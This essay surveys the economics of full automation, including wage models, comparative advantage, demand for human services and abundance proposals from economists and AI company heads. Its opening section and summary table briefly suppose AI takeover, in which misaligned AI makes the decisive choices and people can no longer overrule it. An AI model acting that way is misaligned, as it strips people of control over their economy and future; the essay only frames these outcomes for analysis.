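# What full automation of work would mean for humanity, from abundance to extinction

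## What full automation is and why it threatens wages

Full automation means that machines can do every economically useful task better and more cheaply than people, and that firms use them to do so. No such economy has ever existed, and writers disagree on most of what would follow. Some think people would still work for pay, because customers will always want certain things from a human being. Others expect wages to collapse but nearly everyone to live far better than today. A third group expects the owners of the machines to end up with almost everything. Some writers think humanity would lose control of the economy and the state without any machine rebelling, and others think AI would kill everyone or replace humanity.

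"The end of humanity" can mean three different outcomes in these debates. The first is that every human being dies. The second, usually called disempowerment, is that people survive but permanently lose the ability to shape the economy, the state and their own future. Its most extreme form is an AI takeover, in which AI makes the decisive choices and people can no longer overrule it. The third is the loss of what makes human life worth living, even though everyone is alive and nominally in charge. An argument for one of these outcomes is not enough to establish another. People could be alive but powerless, like well-kept pets, or they could keep all their votes and shares and still find their days empty.

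### What counts as full automation

*The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* (Trammell, 2025) defines full automation as the point at which AI and robots can produce everything people like to consume without human help, using inputs such as electricity that cost less than people now earn for their part in the same output. Automating even most jobs would fall short of this. If machines did 95% of today's tasks, people would still do the other 5%, and they might earn very good money for it.

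Transformative AI, meaning AI able to bring about full automation, has to be cheap as well as capable. A hospital would not replace a nurse with a machine that does the same job for fifty times the nurse's salary.

The definition also allows for some people to keep working. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel's essay on inequality after full automation, counts a job as automated once a machine-made alternative is close enough that buyers do not shift their spending to the human version as the machine version becomes plentiful. Work could be fully automated in that sense even if a few human string quartets still performed.

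### Why machines have raised wages so far

Machines have replaced human work for more than two centuries, and average wages have risen a great deal over that time. *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (Autor, 2015) gives the standard explanation, which is that automation replaces labour in some tasks and complements it in others. The usual example is the cash machine. The United States had about 400,000 of them by 2010, yet the number of bank tellers rose from 500,000 in 1980 to 550,000 in 2010 (Wladawsky-Berger, 2024). Cash machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and tellers spent their time on the work machines could not do. The teller figures stop in 2010, so they miss most of the effect of banking by phone. In a TED talk, Autor calls the general idea the O-ring principle, meaning that automating some of a job's tasks makes the remaining ones more important.

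Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, turn this idea into a model in which tasks are "weak links". Every task is essential, so the scarcest one limits total output however much there is of the others. A small example shows what this does to pay. Suppose a workshop makes tables, and each table needs sawing and finishing. Robots saw and 100 workers finish. With two tasks, and with the model's parameter for how easily one task can stand in for another set to one half, output is

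$$Y = \frac{1}{1/M + 1/H}$$

where $M$ is the amount of sawing and $H$ the amount of finishing. With 100 robots, output is 50. With 900 robots it is 90, and no number of robots can push it past 100, because finishing holds everything up. In a competitive market a worker earns roughly the output that the firm would lose if that worker left, and this amount more than triples between 100 robots and 900. The robots have made the finishers precious.

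Jones and Tonetti also estimate that if no more tasks had been automated after 1950, 87% of the later productivity growth in American private business would not have happened. The estimate is preliminary, and it rests on what they call a "heroic" measurement, since ChatGPT supplied the record of which tasks firms automated and when.

### Complements and substitutes

Capital is everything productive that people can own other than human labour, such as a barber's chair and scissors, a factory, chips, robots or software. The labour share is the part of national income that people receive for their work, and the capital share is the part that goes to the owners of capital.

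Labour and capital are gross complements when having more capital lowers capital's share of income. Trammell and Patel give the example of hammers and hands. A carpenter has little use for a third hammer. If the number of hammers doubles but the number of carpenters stays the same, the income from each hammer falls by more than half relative to a carpenter's wage, so the hammer owners' share of income shrinks. In the workshop, the robot owners' share falls from 50% to 10% as the number of robots rises from 100 to 900.

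Capital and labor are gross substitutes when adding capital raises capital's share of income. For example, a tractor does not need a horse to pull it, so a farm can keep adding tractors and spend a shrinking share of its budget on horses.

Economists measure the difference with the elasticity of substitution, which is how readily firms swap one input for another when relative prices change. Inputs are gross complements when it is below one and gross substitutes when it is above one. Most estimates for labour and capital are well below one, as Albrecht notes in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, though some are close to one. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) puts it at 0.92 for the United States. All these estimates describe economies that still need people, so little can be inferred from them about an economy that does not.

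### When no task is left

If the workshop's robots now learn to do finishing exactly as well as people, the firm can spread its 900 robots and 100 workers evenly over the two tasks. Output rises from 90 to 250. But finishers are no longer scarce, so pay falls back to what it was when there were only 100 robots, and adding more robots does not raise it again.

Full automation would break the historical pattern in which people displaced by machines moved to work that was harder to automate and often paid better. *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (Korinek and Juelfs, 2022) cites an estimate that 63.5% of Americans employed in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. Displaced workers could move because, so far, there have always been jobs that only people could do. Under full automation, machines could do any new job as well.

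Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, describes the same break more generally. Before it, more machines make human skill more valuable and vice versa, but afterwards their contributions to output simply add together. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, find that wages can also start to fall before the last task is automated, if automation advances faster than new capital is built.

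### Wages are not the labour share

Wages can rise while the labour share falls, though people often treat a falling share and falling wages as the same thing. The average wage equals the labour share multiplied by output per worker, so it rises if output per worker grows fast enough to outweigh the fall in the share.

The workshop shows how far the two can part. Pay in the table is set to 100 at the start.

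| Robots beside 100 workers | Pay, if robots only saw | Labour share | Pay, if robots do both tasks | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 50% | 100 | 50% |
| 900 | 324 | 90% | 100 | 10% |
| 9,900 | 392 | 99% | 100 | 1% |

In the two right-hand columns, 100 workers stand beside 900 equally productive robots and earn 10% of all income. Beside 9,900 robots they earn 1%. Their pay has not moved. They are just a smaller part of a much bigger workforce, in the way that Italians earn a small part of the world's income without being poor, a comparison from Trammell, in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*

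Steady pay is only a benchmark, and it depends on constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles output. On that assumption, Trammell argues, adding robots is like adding people while the stock of tools grows in step, so pay stays the same. Pay could even rise if robots take a lot of capital to build compared with ordinary equipment, because much of the new wealth would then go into equipment that makes workers more productive. If robots are very cheap to build, pay could fall.

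There is some evidence that real wages have already grown while labour's share of income fell. The American labour share fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019, according to the official figures that Autor and Kausik use. They estimate that the falling share raised real wages between 1954 and 2019, accounting for about 16% of their growth. But their model assumes competitive markets, and they would expect a fall caused by firms gaining market power to reduce wages directly.

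### How wages themselves could collapse

So a labour share near zero does not by itself make anyone poorer. The threat to wages comes instead from competition with machines. If a machine does a bookkeeper's job for 20,000 dollars a year, no employer will pay a person more than that for bookkeeping alone. Korinek and Juelfs describe the machine's cost as a ceiling on the wage. The ceiling falls as machines get cheaper, and under full automation it falls for every job at once.

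Korinek and Juelfs call labour economically redundant once the machines that replace it cost less than human subsistence, the lowest income a person can survive on. Anyone could still find work at a low enough wage, but that wage would be too low to live on. Labour can become redundant even if machines don't do everything. They imagine an economy that needs one person to press the on-switch each morning. Labour is still essential there, but with many people competing for so little work, the wage can fall below subsistence.

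A high starting price for machines would not protect workers for very long if it kept falling as fast as the cost of computing. Suppose the human job that is most expensive to automate needs a machine costing $1 billion, subsistence costs $1,000, and the machine's cost halves every two years. Korinek and Juelfs calculate that the wage ceiling would fall to subsistence after about 40 years.

Economists disagree about whether the ceiling would fall that far. The answer depends on the machine's cost measured in food, housing and the other things people live on. Restrepo points out that computing power used for one job is not available for another, so human work keeps the value of the computing it saves. He argues that total wages could not end up below their level before AI. Suppose a small group of workers produced in the old way, in a zone without AI. Under constant returns, they would produce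 as much as they used to. If the economy already uses everyone to best effect, moving them there cannot raise output, so they must add at least that much to output where they are.

The argument assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If land or energy is also scarce, people have to bid against machines for it, and Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, argues that wages could fall as a result. In the short run, AI workers could multiply much faster than the railways and factories they need, so each extra worker, human or not, would add less. In the long run, technical progress slows as it nears physical limits, while land and energy stay finite. In the past, when wages fell below subsistence, starvation shrank the workforce, which pushed pay back up. With machines as the marginal workers, wages could fall to the cost of running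 a machine, which may be well below the cost of feeding a person. In January 2025, Barnett guessed there was roughly a one in three chance that wages would fall below subsistence within 20 years. His estimate covers only wages, and he noted that people can also live on dividends, benefits or charity.

### Five views and what they assume

What happens to people therefore depends on much besides wages. The view that paid work survives rests partly on human-intrinsic goods, such as live concerts, which people value partly because a person provides them. Barnett holds the abundance view, and *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) expects wages to collapse and living standards to soar. Trammell and Patel describe how a few owners could end up with nearly everything if governments do not redistribute. Writers who fear disempowerment doubt that human ownership or human government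 would remain effective once neither depends on people. Those who fear extinction mostly worry about misaligned AI, which pursues goals that conflict with what people want.

| View | Who owns the machines | How income reaches people | Do markets last? | Who controls the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People keep paid work | Not decisive | Mainly through wages | Yes, and buyers still want human work | People |
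| Everyone lives well without wages | Most families own at least a little capital | Investments and growing public benefits | Yes, and property stays safe | People, with AI as their workforce |
| A few owners hold almost everything | The richest, who save most and earn the best returns | Mostly through ownership and inheritance, without strong redistribution | Yes, for generations | The owners, under laws that protect them |
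| People lose power without a revolt | People at first, perhaps AI systems later | At the discretion of institutions that no longer need people | Yes, but they serve people less and less | People on paper, AI more and more in practice |
| Humanity dies out or AI replaces it | Human claims stop counting | It stops reaching them | Not in a form that protects people | AI, in most versions misaligned |

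## The view that people will keep paid work

The most reassuring view of full automation is that paid work would survive it. If people could always find buyers for their work, most would still have their own income. Firms and governments would also still need people, which matters to those who fear that people would lose their influence if they were no longer needed. Some who hold this view accept that machines will become better than people at everything, but argue from the economics of trade that people would still have paid work. Others think some tasks will always be too complex for machines, or that buyers will want certain things from a human however good the machine version is.

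### Comparative advantage

The economist David Ricardo showed in 1817 that two countries can both gain from trade even if one makes everything more efficiently. The efficient country gains most by making the goods where its advantage is greatest and buying the rest. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2024) applied this principle of comparative advantage to machines. He argued that firms should use their chips for the work where those chips earn most and leave the rest to people. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* says that people are short of time, while AI is short of computing power.

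Suppose that in one hour a machine can either test 100 drug candidates or translate 50 letters, while a person can test one candidate or translate five letters. The machine is better at both. If each test sells for $10, using the machine for testing brings in $1,000 an hour, so its owner would not use it for translation at less than $20 a letter. A person who charges slightly less than that can earn almost $100 an hour translating, compared with $10 testing drugs.

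Now suppose firms build so many machines that the price of a test falls to 10 cents. An hour of machine time is then worth only $10, machines will translate letters for 20 cents each, and a translator can earn at most $1 an hour. The translator's comparative advantage is exactly as large as before. But if food and shelter cost $2 for every hour that a person can work, the job no longer keeps anyone alive. As a formula, the wage ceiling is

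$$w \le \frac{r}{a}$$

where $w$ is the hourly wage, $r$ is the hourly rent of a machine, and $a$ is the number of hours a person needs to match one machine-hour, in the job where people come closest to matching it. Here $a$ is 10. The wage is below subsistence once $r$ is less than $a$ times the hourly cost of staying alive, which is $20 in the example.

So comparative advantage guarantees that people can do something useful, but not that they will be paid well for it. *Why I'm worried about job loss* makes this objection, and adds that the principle doesn't settle how many jobs there would be or who would get the gains. *Five misunderstandings about AI's labor impacts* defends the principle by pointing out that rich countries still trade with poor ones. The comparison is fair, but many people in poor countries earn very little. When Smith reposted the essay in 2026, he stressed that he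 had called plentiful, well-paid jobs possible, not certain. He also accepts that people would be in trouble if they had to outbid machines for land and electricity.

People and machines might not stay in separate lines of work either. Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, as with energy, food and logistics. If people alone did one of these kinds of work, its supply would stay fixed while machines expanded everything else. Its price would rise until using machines for it became profitable, and the same ceiling would then limit pay there too. People might keep other work, such as crafts or hospitality, for good, but only where wages were already too low to justify the computing power needed to replace them.

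Labour's share of income would also shrink towards zero on this account. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10<sup>16</sup> and 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second, and that all the world's computers might one day perform 10<sup>54</sup>. Even at 10<sup>18</sup> each, all human brains together would perform about 10<sup>28</sup>.

The translator example also assumes that hiring a person costs nothing beyond the wage. In a June 2026 podcast with Trammell and the economist Alex Imas, Patel suggested that firms will eventually organise production around AI workers that think thousands of times faster than people. Trammell agreed and added that a single human step could reduce the speed or quality of the whole product. A firm might then decline to hire the translator even at $1 an hour.

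### An endless supply of hard tasks

People would not have to compete with machines on price if there were always some tasks that machines could not do. Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* shows the conditions under which this would protect wages. Their model breaks work into very small tasks and ranks them by how much computing power a machine needs to perform them. Adding up numbers in a spreadsheet needs hardly any, while walking on two legs over uneven ground needs a great deal. As computing power grows exponentially, machines take over tasks higher in the ranking. The tasks are complements, like sawing and finishing in the workshop, so people earn a premium for doing the ones machines can't yet do.

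Automation raises that premium at first, but it also crowds workers into fewer tasks, and this effect eventually outweighs the first. In one of the paper's examples, there are ten units of capital for each unit of labour, and tasks are very poor substitutes for one another. Wages rise until machines do about 83% of tasks, then fall by about 85%. By the time machines do ten tasks in every eleven, a worker earns no more than a machine, even though the eleventh task still needs a person.

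Building more capital makes labour scarce again and pushes wages back up. The long-run result therefore depends on whether capital accumulates fast enough to keep up with automation, and on what the top of the ranking looks like.

In the hopeful case the ranking has a thick, infinite tail, meaning that human tasks have no maximum complexity and that many of them are very complex. Each year machines take a constant fraction of the tasks that people still have to themselves, and they never reach the last one. Wages rise forever if that fraction stays below

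$$\frac{A - \rho - \delta}{\eta}$$

which is the fastest rate at which capital can keep growing in the long run. $A$ is the output from one unit of capital once machines do nearly everything, $\rho$ is how impatient savers are, $\delta$ is the rate at which capital wears out, and $\eta$ is how much people dislike uneven consumption over time. With the paper's values of 0.5, 0.04, 0.1 and 2, the limit is 18% a year. Wages grow fastest when machines take 9% of the remaining tasks a year. When they take 1% a year, which is the paper's "business-as-usual" scenario, output and wages both grow by about 2% a year, roughly as they have in rich countries over the past century.

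If human tasks do have a maximum complexity, machines eventually reach it, and wages collapse no matter how much people save. Korinek and Suh simulate full automation over 20 years and over five. In the slower case, wages grow slightly and then collapse before the last task is automated, while in the faster case they collapse after about three years. They also simulate a sudden bout of automation that leaves a long tail of hard tasks. Wages collapse there too, but they start to recover around year nine, once there is enough capital to make workers scarce again, though by then many older workers would be at or near retirement age.

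Korinek and Suh note that the brain has finite computing capacity, so there should be some limit to how far the tail of increasingly complex human tasks extends. New kinds of jobs don't remove the limit because, when broken down finely enough, they are combinations of old tasks. Prompt engineering, for example, consists of things like deciding what you want, typing it and judging the reply. Workers also differ in skill. If only some can do the hardest tasks, an ever smaller group earns ever more while everyone else's wages collapse.

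Even an infinite tail might not keep wages rising. If 10% of income in the model goes to a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, wages peak after about ten years, and by year 25 workers no longer earn a premium over machines.

A society could also deliberately keep some work unautomated by reserving jobs such as priest, judge and lawmaker for people. Korinek and Suh find that enough of these "nostalgic jobs" would keep wages growing. They also find that holding automation back to the pace that is best for wages reduces output only slightly at first, but eventually gives up almost all of the output the economy could have produced. Trammell told Patel that he expects such rules to be temporary, because political systems run by AI would probably out-compete the rest if they were much more efficient.

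### Things people want from a person

A concert by a human pianist is a different product from a concert by a robot, for anyone who cares which it is. Trammell's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* shows that even a mild preference of this kind could keep the labour share high. Suppose everyone's satisfaction is

$$u = 10(1 - e^{-K}) + (1 - e^{-L})$$

where $K$ is the quantity of machine-made goods per person and $L$ is the quantity of human services. Machine goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human services at most 1, so people could live very well without any human services. But the number of machines can grow without limit and the number of people can't, so $L$ stays fixed at 1.

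In a competitive market, prices are proportional to the value of one more unit. That value is $10e^{-K}$ for machine goods and $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37, for human services. Multiplying each by its quantity gives the labour share:

$$\frac{e^{-1}}{e^{-1} + 10Ke^{-K}}$$

| Machine goods per person ($K$) | Value of one more unit | Value of all machine goods | Value of all human services | Labour share |
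|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.68 | 3.68 | 0.37 | 9% |
| 5 | 0.067 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 0.37 | 99% |

Between the second row and the third, the quantity of machine goods doubles but the value of each one falls by more than 99%. People have all the cars and clothes they could want, so they spend nearly all their money on each other's work. The result holds for any formula in which the satisfaction from machine goods has a ceiling.

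Human services are also usually a luxury in this example, meaning that richer people spend a larger share of their budget on them. When $K$ is 5 and the average budget is 1, someone with a budget below 0.38 buys none, and someone extremely rich spends about five sixths of their budget on them.

Standard growth models miss this because of two simplifications. They usually have a single good, "output", which people can either consume or turn into capital at a fixed rate. In such a model, labour keeps its share of income only if people remain essential for making everything, including robots. Trammell thinks models should treat consumer goods and capital separately, because robots could build robots without help while people remained the scarce input to what consumers want. The less human work it takes to make robots, the faster they multiply and lose their value. The models also tend to assume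 that rich and poor people divide their budgets in the same proportions, which rules out luxuries.

Live music seems to fit the argument. The concert company Live Nation drew a record 159 million fans in 2025 and took in more than $25 billion, according to Fortune's *AI doesn't end scarcity, it relocates it* (2026). But the $25 billion is revenue, not wages, and wages in all of American arts, entertainment and recreation come to less than 0.6% of GDP, by Trammell's figures.

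### Where else the money could go

Trammell doesn't think his own example describes the future. He expects the taste for human services to slow the fall in the labour share without stopping it, mainly because other things will stay scarce too. The number of natural beaches, historical artefacts and clear flight paths for private jets will be fixed, and the supply of minerals will be limited. Each of these makes up a small part of the economy now, as do human performers. Mining alone is 1.2% of American GDP, about the same as all spending on arts, entertainment and recreation.

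Some spending is meant to outdo a rival. If two countries both double their armies, neither is safer, and both still want more weapons. Defence, cybersecurity, lawsuits and advertising could therefore keep absorbing money however cheap machines become. The amount depends on how much extra spending helps a side win. Military spending can take an ever larger share of income if the better-funded army almost always wins. But if extra lawyers stop making a difference once both sides have plenty, the share spent on lawsuits falls.

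Some people may also have wants that they never satisfy. A utilitarian who thinks that more happy beings make the world better could pay to create happy artificial minds without limit. Others might want more years of life, or research into products that don't exist yet. A single person with unlimited wants who accumulated enough machines could in principle drive labour's share of income to zero.

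Human services also take time to enjoy, and an hour has more competing uses as machine entertainment improves. Trammell changes the formula to show this:

$$u = (1 - L)\,N(1 - e^{-K}) + L$$

$L$ is now the fraction of time a person spends on human services, and $N$ is the quality of what machines offer. Once $N(1 - e^{-K})$ is greater than 1, the best choice of $L$ is zero, even if human services are free. In Trammell's example, someone who prefers a driverless Waymo and can easily afford it wouldn't take an Uber with a human driver even if it were free.

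The most important objection seems to be that new products keep raising the point at which people have enough. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have reasoned that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would then spend everything on singers. A thousand years later, the share of income that goes to singers is still close to zero, because people invented other things to buy, such as cars and smartphones. AI would presumably speed up such invention. Brand loyalty has not protected products in limited supply, either. Coca-Cola's original drink fell from over half of American soda sales in 1940 to under a fifth today, as other companies introduced new drinks.

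### How much human service people would buy

Imas, a professor at the University of Chicago and director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, is more hopeful. In *What will be scarce?*, he describes a "relational sector" of goods and services whose value depends partly on who provides them. He includes nursing, teaching, therapy, childcare and hospitality as well as art, and notes that these kinds of work already employ nearly 50 million Americans. On the Patel podcast, he called the ballerina the wrong example and the doctor a better one. Machines could do the paperwork and the diagnosis, and the doctor's job would survive if patients paid extra to hear the result from a person.

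Imas's main evidence is historical. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2% do now. Food became cheap, people could eat only so much of it, and spending moved to manufactured goods and then to services. He cites work by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri, who attribute more than three quarters of such shifts to rising incomes and the rest to changing prices. If people want more services from other humans as they get richer, growth should move workers into providing them.

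Imas also has experimental evidence that people value human work differently from AI work. Participants bid on art prints, some of which they believed had been made with AI. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of a human-made print and 21% to that of an AI-made one. He infers that people see anything AI makes as reproducible, even when only one copy exists. The experiment supports a premium for human art, but it doesn't show that people would also pay more for human nurses.

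Imas thinks labour's share of income may well fall, but not to zero. Trammell replied in the comments that what rich people buy today is weak evidence of what people will buy in future, because the rich are choosing among today's products. Rich people have probably spent more on human services than poor people since the Dark Ages. Incomes have since grown several hundredfold, but the share that goes to performers is still about zero. Both cite a study of American spending by Joachim Hubmer, which contains evidence for each side. Richer households spend a larger share of their money on labour-intensive goods, yet the overall labour share has fallen because technology has kept making capital more useful.

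By June 2026 Imas and Trammell nearly agreed on what the question was. Imas accepted that labour's share goes to zero if new machine-made products arrive fast enough and the human sector produces nothing similar. Trammell still expected spending on human services to stay small, but said it could go either way. Imas wants economists to measure how much extra people would pay to keep a person in each part of a service, which nobody has done on any scale. These measurements would help a great deal with existing services, but Patel pointed out that no survey can measure demand for products that don't exist yet.

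Restrepo doubts that machines can't replace the human touch. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if the alternative were a tireless system that was as good as the world's best therapists, knew the patient perfectly and was available at any hour. If not, the preference for people is just another obstacle that enough computing power can overcome. He still thinks people may keep working in hospitality and live performance, since replacing them there could take more computing power than it is worth. Those jobs would be familiar and meaningful, but their wages would not rise.

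Autor's argument that automation makes the remaining human tasks more valuable is central to this view, but his more recent work with Neil Thompson is less reassuring. As Imas summarises it, the effect depends on which tasks are automated. Accounting software took over the simple parts of bookkeeping, so the remaining work became more specialised and better paid, and fewer people qualified for it. Inventory systems took over the harder parts of warehouse work, so more people could do the job and wages fell. Autor and Thompson also consider a future in which human expertise loses its economic value. Societies would then need some other way to distribute income and keep democracy stable.

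### Who would pay

Human services can support most people only if those with money keep wanting them. If a small group owns most of the wealth, demand from the typical person is not enough. Patel gave the example of Mark Zuckerberg, who hires martial arts instructors and dancers but keeps most of his fortune in Meta shares, where it pays for data centres. Trammell added that people who never tire of accumulating will save the most and so own most of the wealth in the long run. The labour share of the whole economy would then be close to the share of these people's spending that goes to human workers, which could be almost nothing.

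Imas answered that tycoons have usually ended up buying things and building libraries, partly to win admiration. He also expects the return on investment to fall once people have enough of what machines make, which would encourage the rich to spend. But past tycoons also died, and their heirs often spent the money. Imas conceded that much longer lives would change his argument, and said he had no answer if wealth became so concentrated that a few exceptional people decided the outcome.

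Buyers also need to be able to tell human services from a machine's. Korinek and Suh imagine a robot priest that has more emotional intelligence than any person and makes occasional deliberate mistakes so that nobody can tell it is a robot. If buyers couldn't tell the difference, a human priest would have to compete with the robot on price. Imas lists "provenance certifiers" among the jobs of the future, and the whole market for human services might depend on them.

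Even with honest labels, people selling human services need customers they can reach. Imas limits his hopes mainly to rich countries, where rising incomes could pay for the change. Many poorer countries depend on making standard goods for richer ones. If machines in the rich countries took over that production, the poorer countries could lose their export income before many people at home could afford human services.

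## The view that everyone will live well without wages

Some optimists agree that wages would collapse under full automation but still think most people would be far better off. Barnett and colleagues make this case in *Life after work*. They accept that wages could fall below subsistence, but point out that people also live on investments, rent and government payments such as pensions. Wages are a good guide to living standards today only because most people get most of their income from them.

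The three run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so they have a stake in the answer. They write that they want this future as soon as possible, and the essay ends with a job advertisement for software engineers.

### How people could prosper as wages collapse

When a machine replaces a worker, the work still gets done, and firms can add machines much faster than a human population grows. Barnett and colleagues expect trillions of digital workers and robots, and liken future humanity to the citizens of Qatar, a small minority who live well on the labour of migrants.

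People would need very little of this output to live better than before. In the workshop with 9,900 robots that can do both tasks, the 100 workers earn 1% of the income. A 1% tax on the robots' earnings, paid out to the workers, would almost double their income.

Barnett and colleagues also claim that machines could never take most people's jobs without causing massive growth. That seems too strong. If a machine does a $50,000 job for $49,000, the firm saves $1,000 and the worker loses $50,000. The big gains come later, when machines are much cheaper and there are many more of them.

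Part of the new wealth would reach people through what they own. Most families in rich countries have some savings or property, and Barnett and colleagues expect even small holdings to pay for a comfortable retirement. Suppose output grows tenfold and nearly all of it goes to the owners of capital, who got about 42% of American income in 2019. Capital income would then be about 24 times as large. A family that now gets $3,000 a year from its savings would get about $72,000 if its share of all capital stayed the same.

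Keeping that slice could be difficult. Most of the machines in the larger economy don't exist yet, and whoever pays for them will own them. A family that has lost its wages has to spend its investment income on food and rent, so it can't reinvest as much as a billionaire, and its slice shrinks. Its savings might also be in companies that AI puts out of business. A house provides shelter, but no income unless the family rents it out.

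Barnett and colleagues concede that people with hardly any capital might "live dreary lives, and perhaps even starve". They think the risk is small for citizens of rich democracies, where governments have spent a growing share of national income on people who don't work. So for anyone without savings, the optimistic case depends on governments continuing to support them.

### The comparison with child labour

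The essay's main historical evidence is the end of child labour. On traditional farms, children started work as young as five because their families could not afford to let them play. Machines then let adults produce more per hour. As families stopped needing their children's wages, societies built public schools and outlawed most child labour. Barnett and colleagues think politics played a part, but that the new wealth made the change possible. They expect attitudes to adult work to change in the same way, and suggest that the law may one day treat human labour as superfluous or even inhumane.

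The comparison with children shows that a large group of people can stop earning and end up better off, even without the vote. But machines raised the wages of their parents, who lived with them, loved them and could vote with the children's interests in mind. After full automation, the parents would be out of work too.

The order of events would also differ. Families took their children out of work once they could afford to, whereas full automation would take away adults' wages whether or not they had another income. Supporting children who left the factory for school paid off later because they grew up to be more productive workers, but supporting adults whom no employer will ever need again would bring no such return.

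Pensioners are a closer match, since many of them live for decades on savings and public money. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, note that almost every developed country makes large payments to people whose labour has little market value, especially the old. They see no law of nature that would prevent this from continuing forever. But workers now pay much of the tax that supports pensioners.

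### Whether the money would be enough

Barnett and colleagues call a tenfold rise in output a very conservative estimate of what full automation could do. They write that if tax revenue rose in proportion, the United States could lower its retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year.

In the 2025 fiscal year, the American federal government collected about $5.2 trillion and spent about $7 trillion, including about $1.6 trillion on Social Security, the public pension scheme. The country has about 270 million adults. If revenue rose tenfold to $52 trillion, the amount each adult could get from it would depend on the rest of the budget.

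| Assumption, with no borrowing | Yearly payment per adult |
|---|---|
| All other federal spending stays at today's level | $173,000 |
| The same, but payroll taxes disappear along with wages | $110,000 |
| Pensions keep only their present share of federal spending | $44,000 |

So the government could fund these payments if nearly all the new revenue went into them. Hospitals and the army would then have to run on today's budgets in an economy ten times as large, which might be possible if machines made their services much cheaper. The second row is probably more realistic than the first, because payroll taxes bring in about a third of federal revenue and full automation would eliminate most of them. Even the second row is optimistic, because much of the income tax also falls on wages, so the government would have to tax investment income about as heavily as it now taxes pay.

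People could live well on much less than $150,000. The median income of Americans with any income is about $45,000 a year. Paying every adult that much would cost about $12 trillion a year, which is 39% of today's American economy but only 4% of one ten times as large. According to Barnett and colleagues, developed countries already devote between 15% and 35% of GDP to social spending. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* concedes that a tiny amount of redistribution, together with private charity, might let even the poor "live like kings". But it also gives reasons to expect less redistribution than today, because governments would need their citizens' work less.

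Funding these payments would be harder for the world as a whole. Paying $45,000 to every adult on Earth would take roughly 22% of a world economy ten times its present size, and most of those adults live in countries that might have few machines of their own to tax.

The wealth would also take time to produce. An economy growing 2% a year takes about 116 years to become ten times as large, and one growing 30% a year takes about nine. People who lost their jobs early would need help long before most of the new output existed.

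### What Musk, Altman and Amodei expect

The heads of the large AI companies also talk about abundance, and they too would profit from selling the machines. They disagree about whether full automation is a good idea and who should own AI.

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, promises the most. In September 2026 he predicted a "universal high income" and an age in which robots might produce more than people could consume. Fore (2026) reports in *Elon Musk says money might ‘not even matter’ in the future* that Musk said robots would build a castle for anyone who wanted one, and that money might stop mattering. Fore adds that Musk has made similar predictions for years and keeps pushing back the date.

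The two predictions are hard to reconcile, because a high income is only useful if things have prices. Some things would probably still have prices even if robots built castles for free. Two people who want a castle on the same hill would still need a way to decide who gets the hill, and the same is true of anything else that machines can't make more of.

Musk has been vaguer about who would own the robots and who would pay the income. At the White House a few days later, he told reporters that everyone in the world could have better medical care than he gets now. A reporter replied, "Not if they haven't got a job" (Stanciuc, 2026, *“AI, or SI, pardon me” will give you better healthcare*). Musk answered that jobs have always changed, but that didn't explain how people without wages would pay for the care, which was what the reporter was asking.

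Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, set out a plan for ownership in *Moore's Law for Everything* (Altman, 2021). He expected the price of many kinds of labour to fall towards zero, and proposed taxing companies and land, which he thought would make up most of the value in such a world, and distributing some of the proceeds. He has since become more cautious about automation. In June 2026, he and OpenAI's chief scientist described the company's plans in *Built for broad benefit*, which compares AI with the arrival of electricity in rural America. TechRadar's headline, taken from the plan, was "Entirely automating everything is not the future we want". Altman also expects people to invent new roles after a painful few years, so his position falls between the abundance view and the view that paid work will survive.

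OpenAI's proposals would keep the machines privately owned and give the public a share. Its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI companies and the wider economy on behalf of every citizen. To protect government revenue, the company suggests moving from payroll taxes towards taxes on capital gains, corporate income and automated labour, according to *OpenAI unveils new deal blueprint for superintelligence*. The Decoder quotes OpenAI's warning that the gains could concentrate in a few firms "like OpenAI". In July, dpa-AFX reported, citing the Financial Times, that Altman had proposed giving 5% of OpenAI to an American sovereign wealth fund.

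Markets survive in Altman's version, because falling prices are one way the gains reach people. Fortune (2026) reported in March that he expects a "forever deflationary world" in which GDP might plummet. That could happen even if output rose tenfold. If an economy makes ten times as many goods and prices fall by 95%, GDP in dollars halves. A fixed payment in dollars would then buy twenty times as much, but a mortgage would become much harder to repay.

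Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is the least enthusiastic of the three about a world without jobs. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he calls lasting job loss "undesirable and dangerous" and wants governments to slow it. He suggests tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs, and wage insurance, which would make up the difference when someone has to take a lower-paid job. He would accept the inefficiency these policies cause because he expects AI to raise productivity enough to offset it.

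If the job losses last anyway, Amodei thinks a large part of the workforce will need long-term income support. Taxes on the relevant companies or a higher capital gains tax could fund a basic income, or the state could give everyone an account that holds capital. Here too, private firms and markets would remain. He worries that the economy will get stuck with extremely fast growth and extreme inequality, because growth would be easier to achieve than to share.

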